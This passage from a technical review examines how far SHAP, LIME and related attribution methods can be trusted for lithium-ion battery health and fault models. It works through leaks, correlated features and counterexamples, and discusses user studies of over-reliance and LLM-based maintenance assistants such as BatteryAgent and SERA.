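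Battery features tend to duplicate one another, so deleting the lowest-ranked ones can be a mistake. *State of Health Estimation for Lithium-Ion Batteries Using an Explainable XGBoost Model* (2024) took 12 features from the charging and resting curves of 15 cells, and nearly all had a correlation with capacity stronger than 0.85. If a model relies equally on four near-copies of one signal, SHAP divides that signal's importance among them. A signal with an importance of 0.4 then appears as four features at 0.1 each, all ranked below an unrelated feature at 0.2, and dropping the bottom four removes the most important information.

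The engineer can easily catch mistakes of this kind by retraining the model on the chosen features and testing it on whole cells left out of training, so the decision does not depend on the ranking being right.

### Finding leaks and shortcuts

Attributions have been most clearly useful for exposing faults in data, and some of the best-documented cases come from outside the battery field. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that detected attacks on computer networks with an F1 of 0.984, using only port numbers, addresses and timestamps. SHAP ranked the timestamp as the most important input. The dataset's makers had recorded each type of attack in a separate session, so the model could identify an attack from when it was recorded. Without the timestamp, F1 fell to 0.662. The developers then added an automatic test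 that fails if anyone puts the timestamp back.

In the first version of *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which concerns water-quality sensors, SHAP assigned 99.7 percent of the importance to the columns the researchers had used to calculate the labels and to altered copies of those columns. The model had only reconstructed the labeling rule, and its accuracy had not revealed this.

A battery dataset could leak its fault labels in the same way if all the faulty cells were tested on one rig and a column recorded the rig number. Fault detectors trained without labels, on healthy batteries only, can also rely on misleading cues. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used attribution methods to show that models trained without labels, including anomaly detectors, are often right for the wrong reasons. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to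 its questioner's body language.

In all these cases the leaking input looked wrong to someone who knew how the data had been collected, but a leaking input can also look plausible. Geslin (2023) found that, in a widely used set of fast-charged cells, features encoding the charging conditions made lifetime predictions more accurate because they distinguished between charging protocols. Models built on these features transferred less well to cells that had all been charged in the same way. Geslin found this by comparing features and prediction tasks, without attribution scores. A SHAP ranking might well have put the same features near the top, and a battery expert would have had little reason to object, since fast charging does age cells.

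### Claims that a model has learned electrochemistry

Some studies treat a feature ranking as evidence about the chemistry. *Learning to fuse* (2025) predicts battery lifespan, and its three highest-ranked features describe the discharge capacity, the charging process and the temperature. The paper interprets them as capacity fade, electrochemical stress and heat damage. But all three features change as a cell ages, so a model could use them without representing any of those processes.

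In *Diagnostic-free onboard battery health assessment* (2025), one network estimates the state of each electrode from charging data, and a second reconstructs the voltage curve from those states. SHAP ranked the negative electrode's capacity as the second network's most important input. The paper takes this as support for a separate analysis, which found that the negative electrode had degraded more than the positive one. But a SHAP score depends on both how much an input varies and how strongly the output responds to it, so the high ranking could also come from mild degradation in an electrode to which the voltage is very sensitive.

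In the same study, the first network relied about equally on voltage, capacity and the number of equivalent full cycles for most of the electrode states. Cycle count does not measure aging while a car is parked, so relying on it is a possible weakness, which could be tested with cells that have aged in storage.

*A Unified Framework for Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Battery State of Health Estimation* (Lim and Wong, 2025) applied several attribution methods to a convolutional network, a type that scans a sequence for local patterns. The network estimated SOH on a dataset from McMaster University with an RMSE of 0.01175. SHAP and integrated gradients both ranked SOC and voltage highest, though agreement between methods does not prove physical validity. SOC is a suspicious input for this task because the dataset's values may have been calculated by dividing the charge by the cell's measured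 capacity. If so, they contain part of the answer, since the change in SOC per ampere-hour gives the capacity. The paper's chart of overall importance also averages positive and negative scores, which cancel, so an input that strongly raises some estimates and lowers others can appear unimportant.

*Cycle Life Prediction for Lithium-ion Batteries* concludes that even the most interpretable models, when trained on cells cycled at high currents, can support only "musings" about the underlying physics. It recommends adding diagnostic cycles to aging tests because these cycles measure the different kinds of degradation more directly.

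## Why can an explanation look right when the model is wrong?

Some battery researchers treat agreement between attribution methods as evidence about battery physics. In *Interpretable machine learning for battery health insights*, Etem (2025) trained five kinds of model, from linear regression to gradient boosting, to estimate SOH from impedance spectroscopy. This technique measures a cell's response to a small alternating signal at many frequencies. Because faster processes respond at higher frequencies, analysts can split the cell's resistance into parts. Etem used four parts as inputs, representing diffusion, charge transfer at the electrode surface, the protective film on the electrode, and ohmic resistance.

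All five models were almost perfectly accurate. LIME and SHAP both ranked film resistance as most important in every model, with charge transfer second. Etem took this agreement as support for the "physical validity" of the result.

The result may well be right, because the film uses up lithium as it grows and is a known cause of aging. The agreement also makes it unlikely that the ranking comes from a quirk of one algorithm. But all five models were trained on the same measurements, so their agreement can't rule out an error they share. If the four resistances rose together as the cells aged, a model could have used any of them as a stand-in for age. The usual software for LIME and SHAP ignores correlations between inputs when it changes them, so the two methods aren't independent checks either.

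In the master's thesis *State-of-Health Estimation of Lithium-ion Battery* (Yomjinda, 2025), an LSTM trained on four resistances from impedance data relied most on diffusion resistance, which mattered little in Etem's models. Yomjinda cycled five small cells at a current that would fill them in 24 minutes. Diffusion limits cells more at such high currents, so both rankings could be right for their own cells. But then neither ranking would necessarily apply to a battery that aged in another way.

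### Three models that fit the same laboratory data

Suppose a laboratory ages all its cells in the same way. Resistance growth $r$, in percent, and cycle count $c$, in hundreds, always rise together, so that $r = c$. Three formulas for SOH then fit the data equally well:

- The resistance-only model is $100 - 2r$.
- The shared model is $100 - r - c$.
- The reversed model is $100 - 3r + c$.

The reversed model is physically wrong because its estimate rises by one point with every extra hundred cycles. On laboratory data, its resistance term offsets this error. Infinitely many formulas fit those data, including every $100 - ar - bc$ with $a + b = 2$.

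For a cell with $r = c = 10$, all three models estimate 80 percent. If their average output over the laboratory data is 90 percent, SHAP divides the difference of −10 percentage points between resistance and cycle count. The split depends on how the software fills in an input it treats as absent.

Conditional SHAP fills in unknown inputs only with values that occur together with the known ones. Because $r = 10$ implies $c = 10$, the expected output drops from 90 to 80 as soon as either input is known, and learning the other changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be revealed, each input gets −5.

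Independent SHAP, also called marginal or interventional SHAP, ignores the connection between the inputs and fills in the absent one from the whole dataset, where its average is 5. In the reversed model, setting $r = 10$ with $c = 5$ lowers the prediction by 15, to 75. Raising $c$ to 10 then adds 5.

The table shows the scores for that cell, along with each model's estimate for a battery in ordinary use whose resistance has grown by only 2 percent after 1,000 cycles ($r = 2$, $c = 10$).

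| Model | Conditional SHAP for $r$ and $c$ | Independent SHAP for $r$ and $c$ | Estimate for the field battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance-only | −5, −5 | −10, 0 | 96% |
| Shared | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 88% |
| Reversed | −5, −5 | −15, +5 | 104% |

The reversed model's estimate is impossible, because the battery would hold more charge after 1,000 cycles than when it was new.

Conditional SHAP shows that resistance and cycle count carry the same information in the laboratory, so an engineer could drop one of them without losing accuracy there. But it doesn't identify which input each model uses. Cycle count gets −5 even in the model that uses only resistance. Comparing the three models this way would give the same perfect agreement that Etem found, although one of them estimates 104 percent.

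Independent SHAP shows the formula each model uses. The +5 in the reversed model is a useful warning, since cycling does not restore capacity. But the scores do not show that the laboratory data cannot distinguish between the models. An engineer might read the zero in the resistance-only model as evidence that cycling does no harm, when the training software could just as easily have produced the shared model. Only a capacity test on the field battery would show whether 96 or 88 is closer to its actual capacity.

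Independent SHAP also had to evaluate the models at $r = 10$ and $c = 5$, a combination that no laboratory cell had. Critics are sometimes right to object to such inputs. For example, physics ties a rested cell's voltage to its SOC everywhere, so a model's output for a full cell at an empty cell's voltage will never matter. Resistance and cycle count, however, rise together only because of the test program, and the field battery does not follow that pattern. Evaluating the models outside the laboratory data exposed the reversed model. An engineer therefore needs to know why two inputs are correlated before choosing a version of SHAP.

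Many papers report "SHAP values" without saying which version they used. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), SHAP's inventors originally defined it conditionally, but the most common software uses the independent version. Shapley values are supposed to give a score of zero to any input the model ignores, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the independent version guarantees this. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) finds a similar problem in a common measure of an input's overall importance. Under that measure, an input gets zero only if it is independent of the target and of all other inputs, and few battery measurements are.

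### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if it matches what an expert expects and faithful if it matches what the model computes. Physical validity is a property of the model, and the three formulas show that an explanation can be plausible or faithful even when the model is not physically valid.

Conditional SHAP's explanation of the reversed model looks plausible because experts expect both resistance growth and cycling to lower SOH, but it is unfaithful because the model adds points for cycling. The independent scores of −15 and +5 are faithful but implausible, so experts can use them to spot the model's error.

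The shared model's error is harder to catch because its independent scores of −5 and −5 are both plausible and faithful. If a capacity test showed that the field battery's true SOH was 96 percent, the model's estimate would still be 8 points too low. Even a perfectly faithful method would not have prevented this, because the explanation was for a laboratory cell, and the model was right about that cell.

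Battery studies often treat a plausible explanation as evidence of what the model has learned. *Dynamic Loss Balancing for Joint SOH and RUL Prediction of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) examined a transformer's attention maps to confirm that it had captured physical degradation and not superficial correlations. Attention was concentrated where the charger switches from constant current to constant voltage, which is plausible because the switch comes earlier as a cell ages. But in laboratory cycling, the model could also use the timing of the switch to infer the cycle count, and the attention map might look the same either way.

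*Universal Battery Degradation Forecasting Driven by Foundation Model* (2026) compared LIME maps from competing models with those from its own model. On several datasets, competitors whose maps were more similar to those of its own model had lower errors. But models that make similar forecasts might well have similar maps, and the comparison does not test whether any of the maps is faithful. *Interpretable Battery Aging without Extra Tests via Neural-Assisted Physics-based Modelling* warns that explanations attached to a model without physical guidance may not reflect how the battery really degrades.

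An implausible explanation can be informative. Yomjinda rested the cells for 40 days after 100 cycles, then cycled them 100 more times. The LSTM's error fell from 0.99 to 0.75 percent, which on its own suggested a better model, but its feature importances no longer matched the correlations between each resistance and SOH. The network now relied heavily on past capacity. Yomjinda describes this as a loss of diagnostic ability, but the importance scores may have been faithful. They showed that the network was extending a trend and was of little use to an engineer looking for the cause of aging.

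Experts are likely to investigate a surprising score and accept an expected one, so an error that matches the expected chemistry gets less scrutiny. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in fraud detection. In the study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases with and without Shapley explanations. No version of the explanations improved their performance, but explanations consistently made them more confident. The study did not test whether plausible explanations had a stronger effect than surprising ones.

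### Disagreement between methods and between training runs

Attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction, as LIME and SHAP did for the two-sign fault detector. Rankings can also change when a developer retrains the model.

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three explanation methods on small networks that predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines. It applied integrated gradients and occlusion to an LSTM. Occlusion sets a small patch of the input to its average value and records how much the prediction changes. For a transformer, the paper used the attention weights, which could point to moments in time but not to a sensor.

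All three methods looked reliable when the researchers added 5 percent noise to the inputs, because the importance rankings before and after had a correlation of about 0.98. But when they retrained the LSTM from a different random start, the correlation between the two networks' rankings was only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion.

Part of that gap may be real. Two networks trained on the same data can use different sensors, just as the three SOH formulas use resistance and cycle count differently. Both rankings could then be faithful, but an engineer could not tell from either which part of the engine was wearing out. Comparing several training runs is therefore an easy way to find rankings that depend on chance. A ranking that stays the same across runs may still reflect a bias in the data that every run learned.

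Stable explanations can also come from inaccurate models. In *Through the Lens of Explainability*, Benguessoum, Lourenço and colleagues predicted how many runs an industrial furnace had left before a failure. The network with the most stable explanations had an RMSE of 36.59 runs, compared with 9.59 for the most accurate one.

### Proofs that SHAP can credit the wrong input

Explanations can also mislead when inputs are unrelated. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two unrelated inputs, each either 0 or 1. To apply it to a battery, suppose the first is 1 when a cell is warm and the second is 1 when it is charging fast.

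| Cell | Model output |
|---|---|
| Warm, charging fast | 1 |
| Warm, charging slowly | 1 |
| Cold, charging fast | 1.5 |
| Cold, charging slowly | −0.5 |

For a warm cell that is charging fast, temperature alone determines the output. The average output is 0.75. Adding temperature first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1, and charging speed then adds nothing. Adding charging speed first raises it by 0.5, to 1.25, and temperature then lowers it by 0.25. Averaging the two orders gives temperature a score of 0 and charging speed a score of 0.25, so an engineer who trusted the scores would investigate the charger.

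The zero arises because two contributions of opposite sign cancel. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the same effect and notes that using Shapley values to measure importance over a whole dataset avoids it, because the contributions are then never negative. However, such a measure doesn't explain any single estimate.

Several proofs generalize the example. In these proofs, an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give a relevant input a score of zero and an irrelevant one a nonzero score. In an example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the irrelevant input has the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant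 input can outrank a relevant one. Kumar's *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), a study of soil failure during earthquakes, also found that the input behind a physically wrong prediction could rank last of four under SHAP.

These results show that such errors are possible but not how often they occur in practice. Whether a score misleads also depends on what the user wants to know. SHAP divides the difference between one output and the average output among the input features, and in the table it does so correctly. The error comes from reading the score as showing what this particular output depends on, which is a natural reading when someone asks why an alarm went off.

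*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the problem lies in the quantity SHAP divides among the inputs, not in Shapley values themselves. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes replacing that quantity with one that gives a set of inputs a value of 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. In the warm-cell example, temperature then correctly scores 1 and charging speed 0. For a numerical estimate such as SOH, engineers would have to set a tolerance, such as one point, for what counts as the same prediction.

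The corrected scores can also hide an error because they have no sign. In the resistance example, with $r$ and $c$ free to vary separately, the resistance-only model would score 1 for resistance and 0 for cycle count. The shared and reversed models need both inputs, so each would score 0.5 for resistance and 0.5 for cycle count, and engineers would lose the warning that cycling raises the reversed model's estimate. The guarantee also has to hold for every combination of inputs in the permitted range, including impossible ones, unless engineers exclude them.

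### Plots that slope the right way

Engineers often plot an input's SHAP score against its value for many cases. In such a plot, the score for cycle count can fall steadily even if the model does not lower its SOH estimate when only cycle count rises. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a model of heart disease. The SHAP score for age rose with age, suggesting that older patients were at higher predicted risk, but when the researchers changed only one patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The change in age had also altered the scores of other inputs, which the plot did not include.

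Such a plot shows the model's response exactly if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions of one input each. Günther and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If each SHAP score has a variance of at most $\varepsilon$ among similar cases once its own input is known, then some additive model matches the real one with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For ten inputs and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 squared points of SOH, the root-mean-square difference would be at most one point.

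A proposed "explanation card" accompanies the scores. Its software takes the 50 most similar cases, changes one input at a time in each, and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes as a band around the plot. The plot reflects the model's response in that neighborhood if the band is narrow, and the user should disregard the plot if the band is wide.

This corrects a common misreading, but the card validates only the explanation, not the model. All three SOH formulas are additive, so their bands would have zero width. The reversed model's plot for cycle count would slope upward, which an engineer might notice, but the shared model would pass without warning.

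### How far do better data, grouping and removal tests help?

Defenders of attributions can point to several improvements, and the three formulas show what each one achieves.

Better background data would include field batteries in which resistance and cycle count vary separately. Conditional SHAP would then correctly give cycle count no credit in the resistance-only model and a positive score in the reversed model. But a developer who had such data, with measured capacities, could test the models on it directly and would see the estimate of 104 percent without SHAP. Without measured capacities, the data could still be used to check the sign of each input's effect.

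Grouping related inputs removes the arbitrary division of credit between them. If resistance and cycle count form one group called "signs of aging", all three models give it −10 under both versions of SHAP. This group score is stable and faithful, but it hides the separate scores of −15 and +5 that reveal the reversed model's error. Group scores suit a user who wants to know whether aging or temperature lowered an estimate, but a developer looking for errors needs the separate scores.

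Removal tests check faithfulness directly. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes a simple one, which replaces inputs with baseline values one at a time, in order of their scores. If the scores are faithful, replacing the inputs that have the highest positive scores should quickly lower the output. For the cell with $r = c = 10$, replacing $r$ with its average of 5 raises the resistance-only estimate by 10 points, and replacing $c$ changes nothing. In the reversed model, replacing $r$ raises the estimate by 15 points, and replacing $c$ lowers it by 5. The independent scores pass this test, and the conditional ones fail it.

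In a removal test on their jet-engine models, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the top-ranked 20 percent of sensor readings with averages. The predicted life changed by about 36 cycles when the ranking came from integrated gradients, 35 when it came from occlusion and 13 when it came from attention. They recommend publishing the curve from this test next to any heatmap meant for maintenance engineers, and advise against using attention to identify a faulty sensor.

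The comparison somewhat favors the first two methods, because they use the same averages as their baseline. The attention results also came from a different network. The study does not report how far the prediction would move if a random 20 percent of readings were replaced, so the 36-cycle shift is hard to judge. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues likewise found that SHAP with a baseline of zero did best on their removal test, even though its rankings disagreed with those of versions that use real data.

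Replacing readings with averages can also create records that would never occur in practice, and a network's output may change because those records are unrealistic. A developer can avoid this by deleting the input and retraining, but that tests a new model. In the resistance example, retraining without cycle count alone or resistance alone loses no accuracy, so each input would look useless, although a model without both could only guess the average.

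### Have battery researchers tested faithfulness?

In *Interpretable Battery SOH Prediction*, Islam and Namkoong (2026) trained four hybrid neural networks on NASA's battery data. They divided the inputs into five groups: time, capacity, voltage, the incremental capacity curve and that curve's peaks. They combined two Shapley-based methods with an ablation analysis, which removes inputs and measures the effect. The incremental capacity curve and capacity consistently mattered most.

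Agreement between attribution methods is stronger evidence when combined with ablation, which tests how the networks behave when information is missing. However, Islam and Namkoong use the area under the ablation curve to weigh the networks' precision against their robustness, not to check whether each Shapley ranking is faithful. The high rank of capacity is unsurprising, since state of health is calculated from it.

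Other battery studies rely on weaker checks. Lim and Wong call their use of several attribution methods a form of "cross-validation", but acknowledge that SHAP and LIME struggle with correlated inputs. Methods can agree because they share a weakness. Hertel and colleagues ran a stricter test on artificial time series, in which a known formula supplied the correct scores. Battery researchers could generate artificial aging data in the same way, and include cells whose resistance and cycle count do not rise together.

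## Do explanations help the people who run and repair battery systems?

An attribution can pass a faithfulness test and still be useless to the person who receives it. A technician who learns that temperature added 0.35 to a fault score still doesn't know which module to open. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a survey of the field, finds that researchers rarely design explanations for a particular audience. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* concludes that no single method can meet the needs of control rooms, plant owners, regulators and modelers.

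### What each person has to decide

| Person | Decision | Least information that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Release the model, retrain it or drop an input | An input that works only in the laboratory data, such as cycle count standing in for age |
| Safety assessor | Accept or reject the safety case | One permitted condition in which the estimate breaks a limit |
| Grid-battery operator | Keep a rack running, reduce its power or disconnect it | Which rack, how urgent the problem is and how often such alarms are real |
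| Repair technician | Which module to open and what to replace | The position of the suspect cell and a measurement that would confirm the fault |
| Buyer of a used battery | Whether to buy, and at what price | The margin of error on the stated SOH |

Attribution scores mostly help the developer. Suppose a buyer needs at least 45 kWh from a used 60 kWh battery with a stated SOH of 82 percent. If the margin of error is 3 points, the battery holds at least 47.4 kWh and the buyer can go ahead. If it is 10 points, the battery may hold only 43.2 kWh. A chart of what lowered the estimate would not show whether the battery holds enough.

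For operators, the costs of a fault and of an inspection matter as much as the fault's cause. *BatteryAgent* puts the cost of an undetected fault in an electric car at 5 million yuan and the cost of an inspection at 8,000. If an inspection always finds the fault and prevents the damage, it is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 1 in 625 (8,000/5,000,000). At those costs, an alarm is worth inspecting even if the detector gives 300 false alarms for every real fault. An explanation that makes it easier to dismiss an alarm could therefore do harm.

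### A maintenance assistant for a grid battery

In *From inconsistency to decision* (2026), Qu, Wang and colleagues in Shanghai and Aachen tried to turn measurements from a working grid battery in Weihai, China, into maintenance advice. The battery has 3,564 LFP cells in nine packs, and the eight months of data cover more than 440 charges and discharges.

Their software first selects comparable operations, which must last at least 90 minutes at a high and steady current. For each pack it then calculates the voltage spread between the highest and lowest cell, the number of cells with outlying voltages, the temperature differences and the SOH. It stores these figures in a dated record. Separately, a language model condensed ten review articles into short notes on causes and remedies, and people then checked the notes.

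When an engineer asks a question, one language-model agent decides whether the answer needs records, notes or both. Other agents retrieve them and write a few short points. Answers that use the notes have tags showing which points come from the literature and which come from the model itself.

The record for October 5, 2024 shows how this could lead to action. It lists one out-of-line cell in pack 1, two in pack 3 and one in pack 9. According to the notes, the weakest cell in a series string limits the whole pack because charging has to stop when the first cell is full. An engineer could reasonably inspect pack 3 first. But pack 8, which had no out-of-line cells, had the largest momentary voltage spread, at 113 mV compared with 76 mV in pack 3, so the choice depends on which indicator the engineer trusts.

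The record gives the number of suspect cells in a pack of 396 but not their positions, which a technician needs most. The software scores every cell before it counts the suspect ones, so adding the suspect cells' ID numbers to the record should be easy.

Qu and colleagues tested the system on 30 questions designed with experienced engineers. Five battery experts rated the answers from 0 to 5, and the best language model averaged 4.85 on questions about the data. The system reduced the average response time by 81.4 percent and the labor cost per question by 98.7 percent. The human response times used for comparison came from one engineer, who was also one of the five raters.

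These results show that the system answers quickly and that experts like the answers, but not that it improves maintenance, because nobody acted on the advice and checked the outcome. Every pack also stayed healthy throughout, by the system's own estimates, so there was no badly worn pack to detect.

Some of the instructions to the language model are also worrying. The researchers told it never to refuse an analysis for lack of data unless there were no records, and not to mention missing days unless they directly affected the interpretation. An operator who asks about three months could get a confident answer based on two days. They also described one temperature index as running from 0 to 1, with higher values better, but the values in the sample record are around 0.0004. A language model that took this literally would report severe unevenness in every pack.

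### BatteryAgent: a diagnosis from a table

BatteryAgent, the Tsinghua University system that passes SHAP rankings to a language model, also identifies the type of fault. A tree ensemble calculates a fault score from features of each charge, such as the largest temperature difference in the pack. The language model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the eight highest-ranked features and a table in which experts linked each feature strongly or weakly to six types of fault. It then writes a verdict, a cause and maintenance advice.

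The data came from 347 electric cars, 55 with confirmed faults, and no car's charges appeared in both the training and test data. BatteryAgent scored 98.6 percent on AUROC, the chance that a faulty example gets a higher fault score than a healthy one. The next best method scored 94.5 percent.

The researchers also removed parts of the system and tested it on 100 abnormal and 100 normal samples:

| Version | Abnormal samples missed |
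|---|---|
| Complete system | 1 |
| Without SHAP scores | 11 |
| Without the expert table | 27 |
| Tree ensemble alone | 49 |

The comparison may favor the complete system, because the language model could also answer "warning", which the researchers accepted as a valid intermediate result.

This is evidence that BatteryAgent detects faulty cars, but not that it names the right fault, because the dataset labels cars only as normal or abnormal. For one abnormal car, BatteryAgent rated the severity of an internal short circuit at 3.68 out of 5 on average over 50 successive charges, and the risk of thermal runaway at 2.79. The researchers cite the small variation between charges as a sign of consistency, but a system that made the same mistake every time would be just as consistent.

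The table cannot separate some faults. It strongly links the lowest starting voltage, the correlation between cell voltages, and the ratio of pack voltage to cell voltage to both an internal short circuit, which may be an emergency, and cells drifting apart, which may only need balancing. It also strongly links all three temperature features to both thermal runaway and a cooling fault. When either set of features ranks highest, the language model has to choose between the two faults using the remaining features or its general knowledge, and the report may sound equally certain either way.

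The written diagnosis is also not strictly an explanation of the prediction, because the SHAP scores explain the tree ensemble's output, which the language model can overturn in borderline cases. When it does, the scores explain a result that differs from the system's final one.

Developers could test where the text comes from by changing one input at a time:

- They could swap two fault types in the table and leave the SHAP scores alone. If "short circuit" turns into "cooling fault", the named cause came from the table.
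- They could give the language model the SHAP scores of a different car. If the diagnosis barely changes, the text does not depend on the scores.

Neither test would show whether the diagnosis is right. To check that, developers need packs that technicians have opened, such as those from the recalled cars that Li, Che and colleagues used to train their fault classifier.

### SERA: changing the words to see what happens

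In *SERA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a system that forecasts SOH. SERA writes two descriptions of a cell's recent aging, one using fixed rules and one using a language model. Each has seven entries, including the trend, the risk level, the likely aging mechanism and a key figure such as the slope of the SOH curve. The forecaster converts both descriptions into numbers and combines them with the measurements.

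The data came from 124 LFP cells fast-charged at 30 °C, with separate cells for training and testing. From 30 cycles of history, SERA forecast the next 90 with an average error of 0.22 points of SOH, 37.3 percent lower than the 0.36 for the same forecaster without descriptions. The rule-based description alone reduced the error to 0.26, so most of the improvement came without a language model.

The researchers then edited the descriptions for 200 samples at each forecast length, without changing the measurements, and checked whether the forecast moved in the expected direction.

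| Edit | Forecasts that moved as expected | Average change in SOH after 90 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Slope changed to steep | 100% at every length | −25.5 points |
| Trend changed to accelerating | 87 to 100% | −1.2 points |
| Mechanism changed to lithium plating | 51 to 99.5% | −1.3 points |
| Risk changed to high | 19 to 58.5% | −0.03 points |
| Steep slope, accelerating trend, high risk and plating together | 100% at every length | −25.1 points |

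The steep slope alone had about the same effect as all four edits together, so the words added almost nothing. The forecaster relied mainly on the slope, which comes from the same SOH measurements it already had, but a maintenance engineer who read "high risk, lithium plating" beside a falling forecast would naturally assume that the forecast fell for those reasons. The plating label is inferred from the slope, resistance, temperature and charging time, without any detection of lithium metal.

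The size of the slope effect is also a concern. Changing one entry lowered the forecast by 25 points although the cell's measurements were the same, so an error in the written description could outweigh the measurements. The test may exaggerate the effect, because a healthy history and a steep slope would not normally occur together. Even so, it is much more informative than reading the descriptions to see whether they seem sensible.

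### Do people make better decisions?

None of the controlled studies described here involved people who operate, repair or buy batteries. The closest evidence comes from factory inspection, medicine and security, and it is mixed.

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from a Siemens electronics factory, where workers each inspected 200 product images (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). All of them saw an AI system's quality score, and some also saw a heatmap marking the suspected defect. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and defective products, was 96.3 percent with heatmaps and 88.6 percent without. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9 percent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4 percent for the others, and took no longer.

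The same researchers found that heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent among 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. But the radiologists who saw heatmaps overruled only 50.8 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 57.7 percent for those who did not. Their accuracy improved because they agreed with the AI more often when it was right.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to reviewing battery alarms. In the study, 57 people with some knowledge of AI were asked to judge 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detector was right on 14 of them.

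| | No explanation | Dashboard with SHAP and other tools | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70 percent, so the chat gave almost no benefit beyond blind agreement. It also made people far more likely to abandon a correct judgment. The EU's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to guard against such over-reliance, and a fluent explanation may make that harder.

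Other experiments with written explanations had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people received AI predictions about incomes and school results. Written explanations made them rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and did not measurably improve their accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points but did not help participants distinguish good advice from bad.

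*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining an AI's answers improved people's accuracy on logic questions but not on visual puzzles. On the puzzles, participants' accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence, but their accuracy was 48.8 percent. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, participants scored 48.5 percent with the AI's answer alone and 72.5 percent with a written explanation as well. The AI itself scored 60 percent. The explanations probably helped because readers can check a verbal argument step by step. Even with an explanation, participants corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

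A battery explanation is more likely to help if the recipient can check it too. An engineer can check "Cell 212 in pack 3 fell 40 mV below its neighbors during the last rest" against a voltage record, much as a factory worker can inspect the component a heatmap highlights. A feature-importance score of 0.35 for temperature gives the engineer nothing comparable to check. Ranges, such as "this alarm would clear if the temperature difference were between 0 and 4 °C", may also be easier to use than scores. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared several formats, including feature-importance scores, and found that only ranges of this kind significantly improved both users' understanding and the trust they showed in their decisions.

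Error rates may not be enough either. Cohen and colleagues found that showing the AI's probabilities was no better than showing only its answer in either task, although Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work in which uncertainty information improved decisions.

### Evidence from control rooms

Researchers studying energy control rooms have mostly asked operators what they think of a tool. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed a dashboard to five operators from a German coal plant. The operators rated a chart of how much each sensor contributed to an anomaly as the most helpful explanation, because it would show them where to send a field operator. They agreed that the AI should raise alerts but never intervene on its own. The study had no group without explanations, so it could not test whether the chart improves decisions.

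*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight senior operators who use a congestion-management tool at the grid company TenneT. The operators completed most tasks without help and rated the tool as easy to use, but the study did not test any cases in which the tool's advice was poor. *Evaluating explainability of time series models* went a little further by testing whether explanations helped 14 operators at two industrial sites predict what a model would do. This measured how well they understood the model, not whether they made good decisions about the plant.

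*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compared two groups in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group received AI advice together with the root cause of the predicted failure, and the other received neither, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

A useful trial for batteries would show every operator the same alarms but give explanations to only some operators. It would include enough false alarms and missed faults to measure over-reliance. It would also use packs that technicians had already opened, so that each case had a known answer.

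## Can a battery model be built so that its physics can be read?

Engineers would need fewer explanations if they could read the model itself. Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for building such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that people can use it, or so that it obeys what they already know about the field. For example, a model may be limited to a short formula or a sum of separate effects, or it may have to follow a physical law or a rule that its output rises with a certain input. Interpretability therefore comes in degrees, from a formula that an engineer can grasp as a whole to a network that obeys one such rule and is otherwise opaque.

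### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

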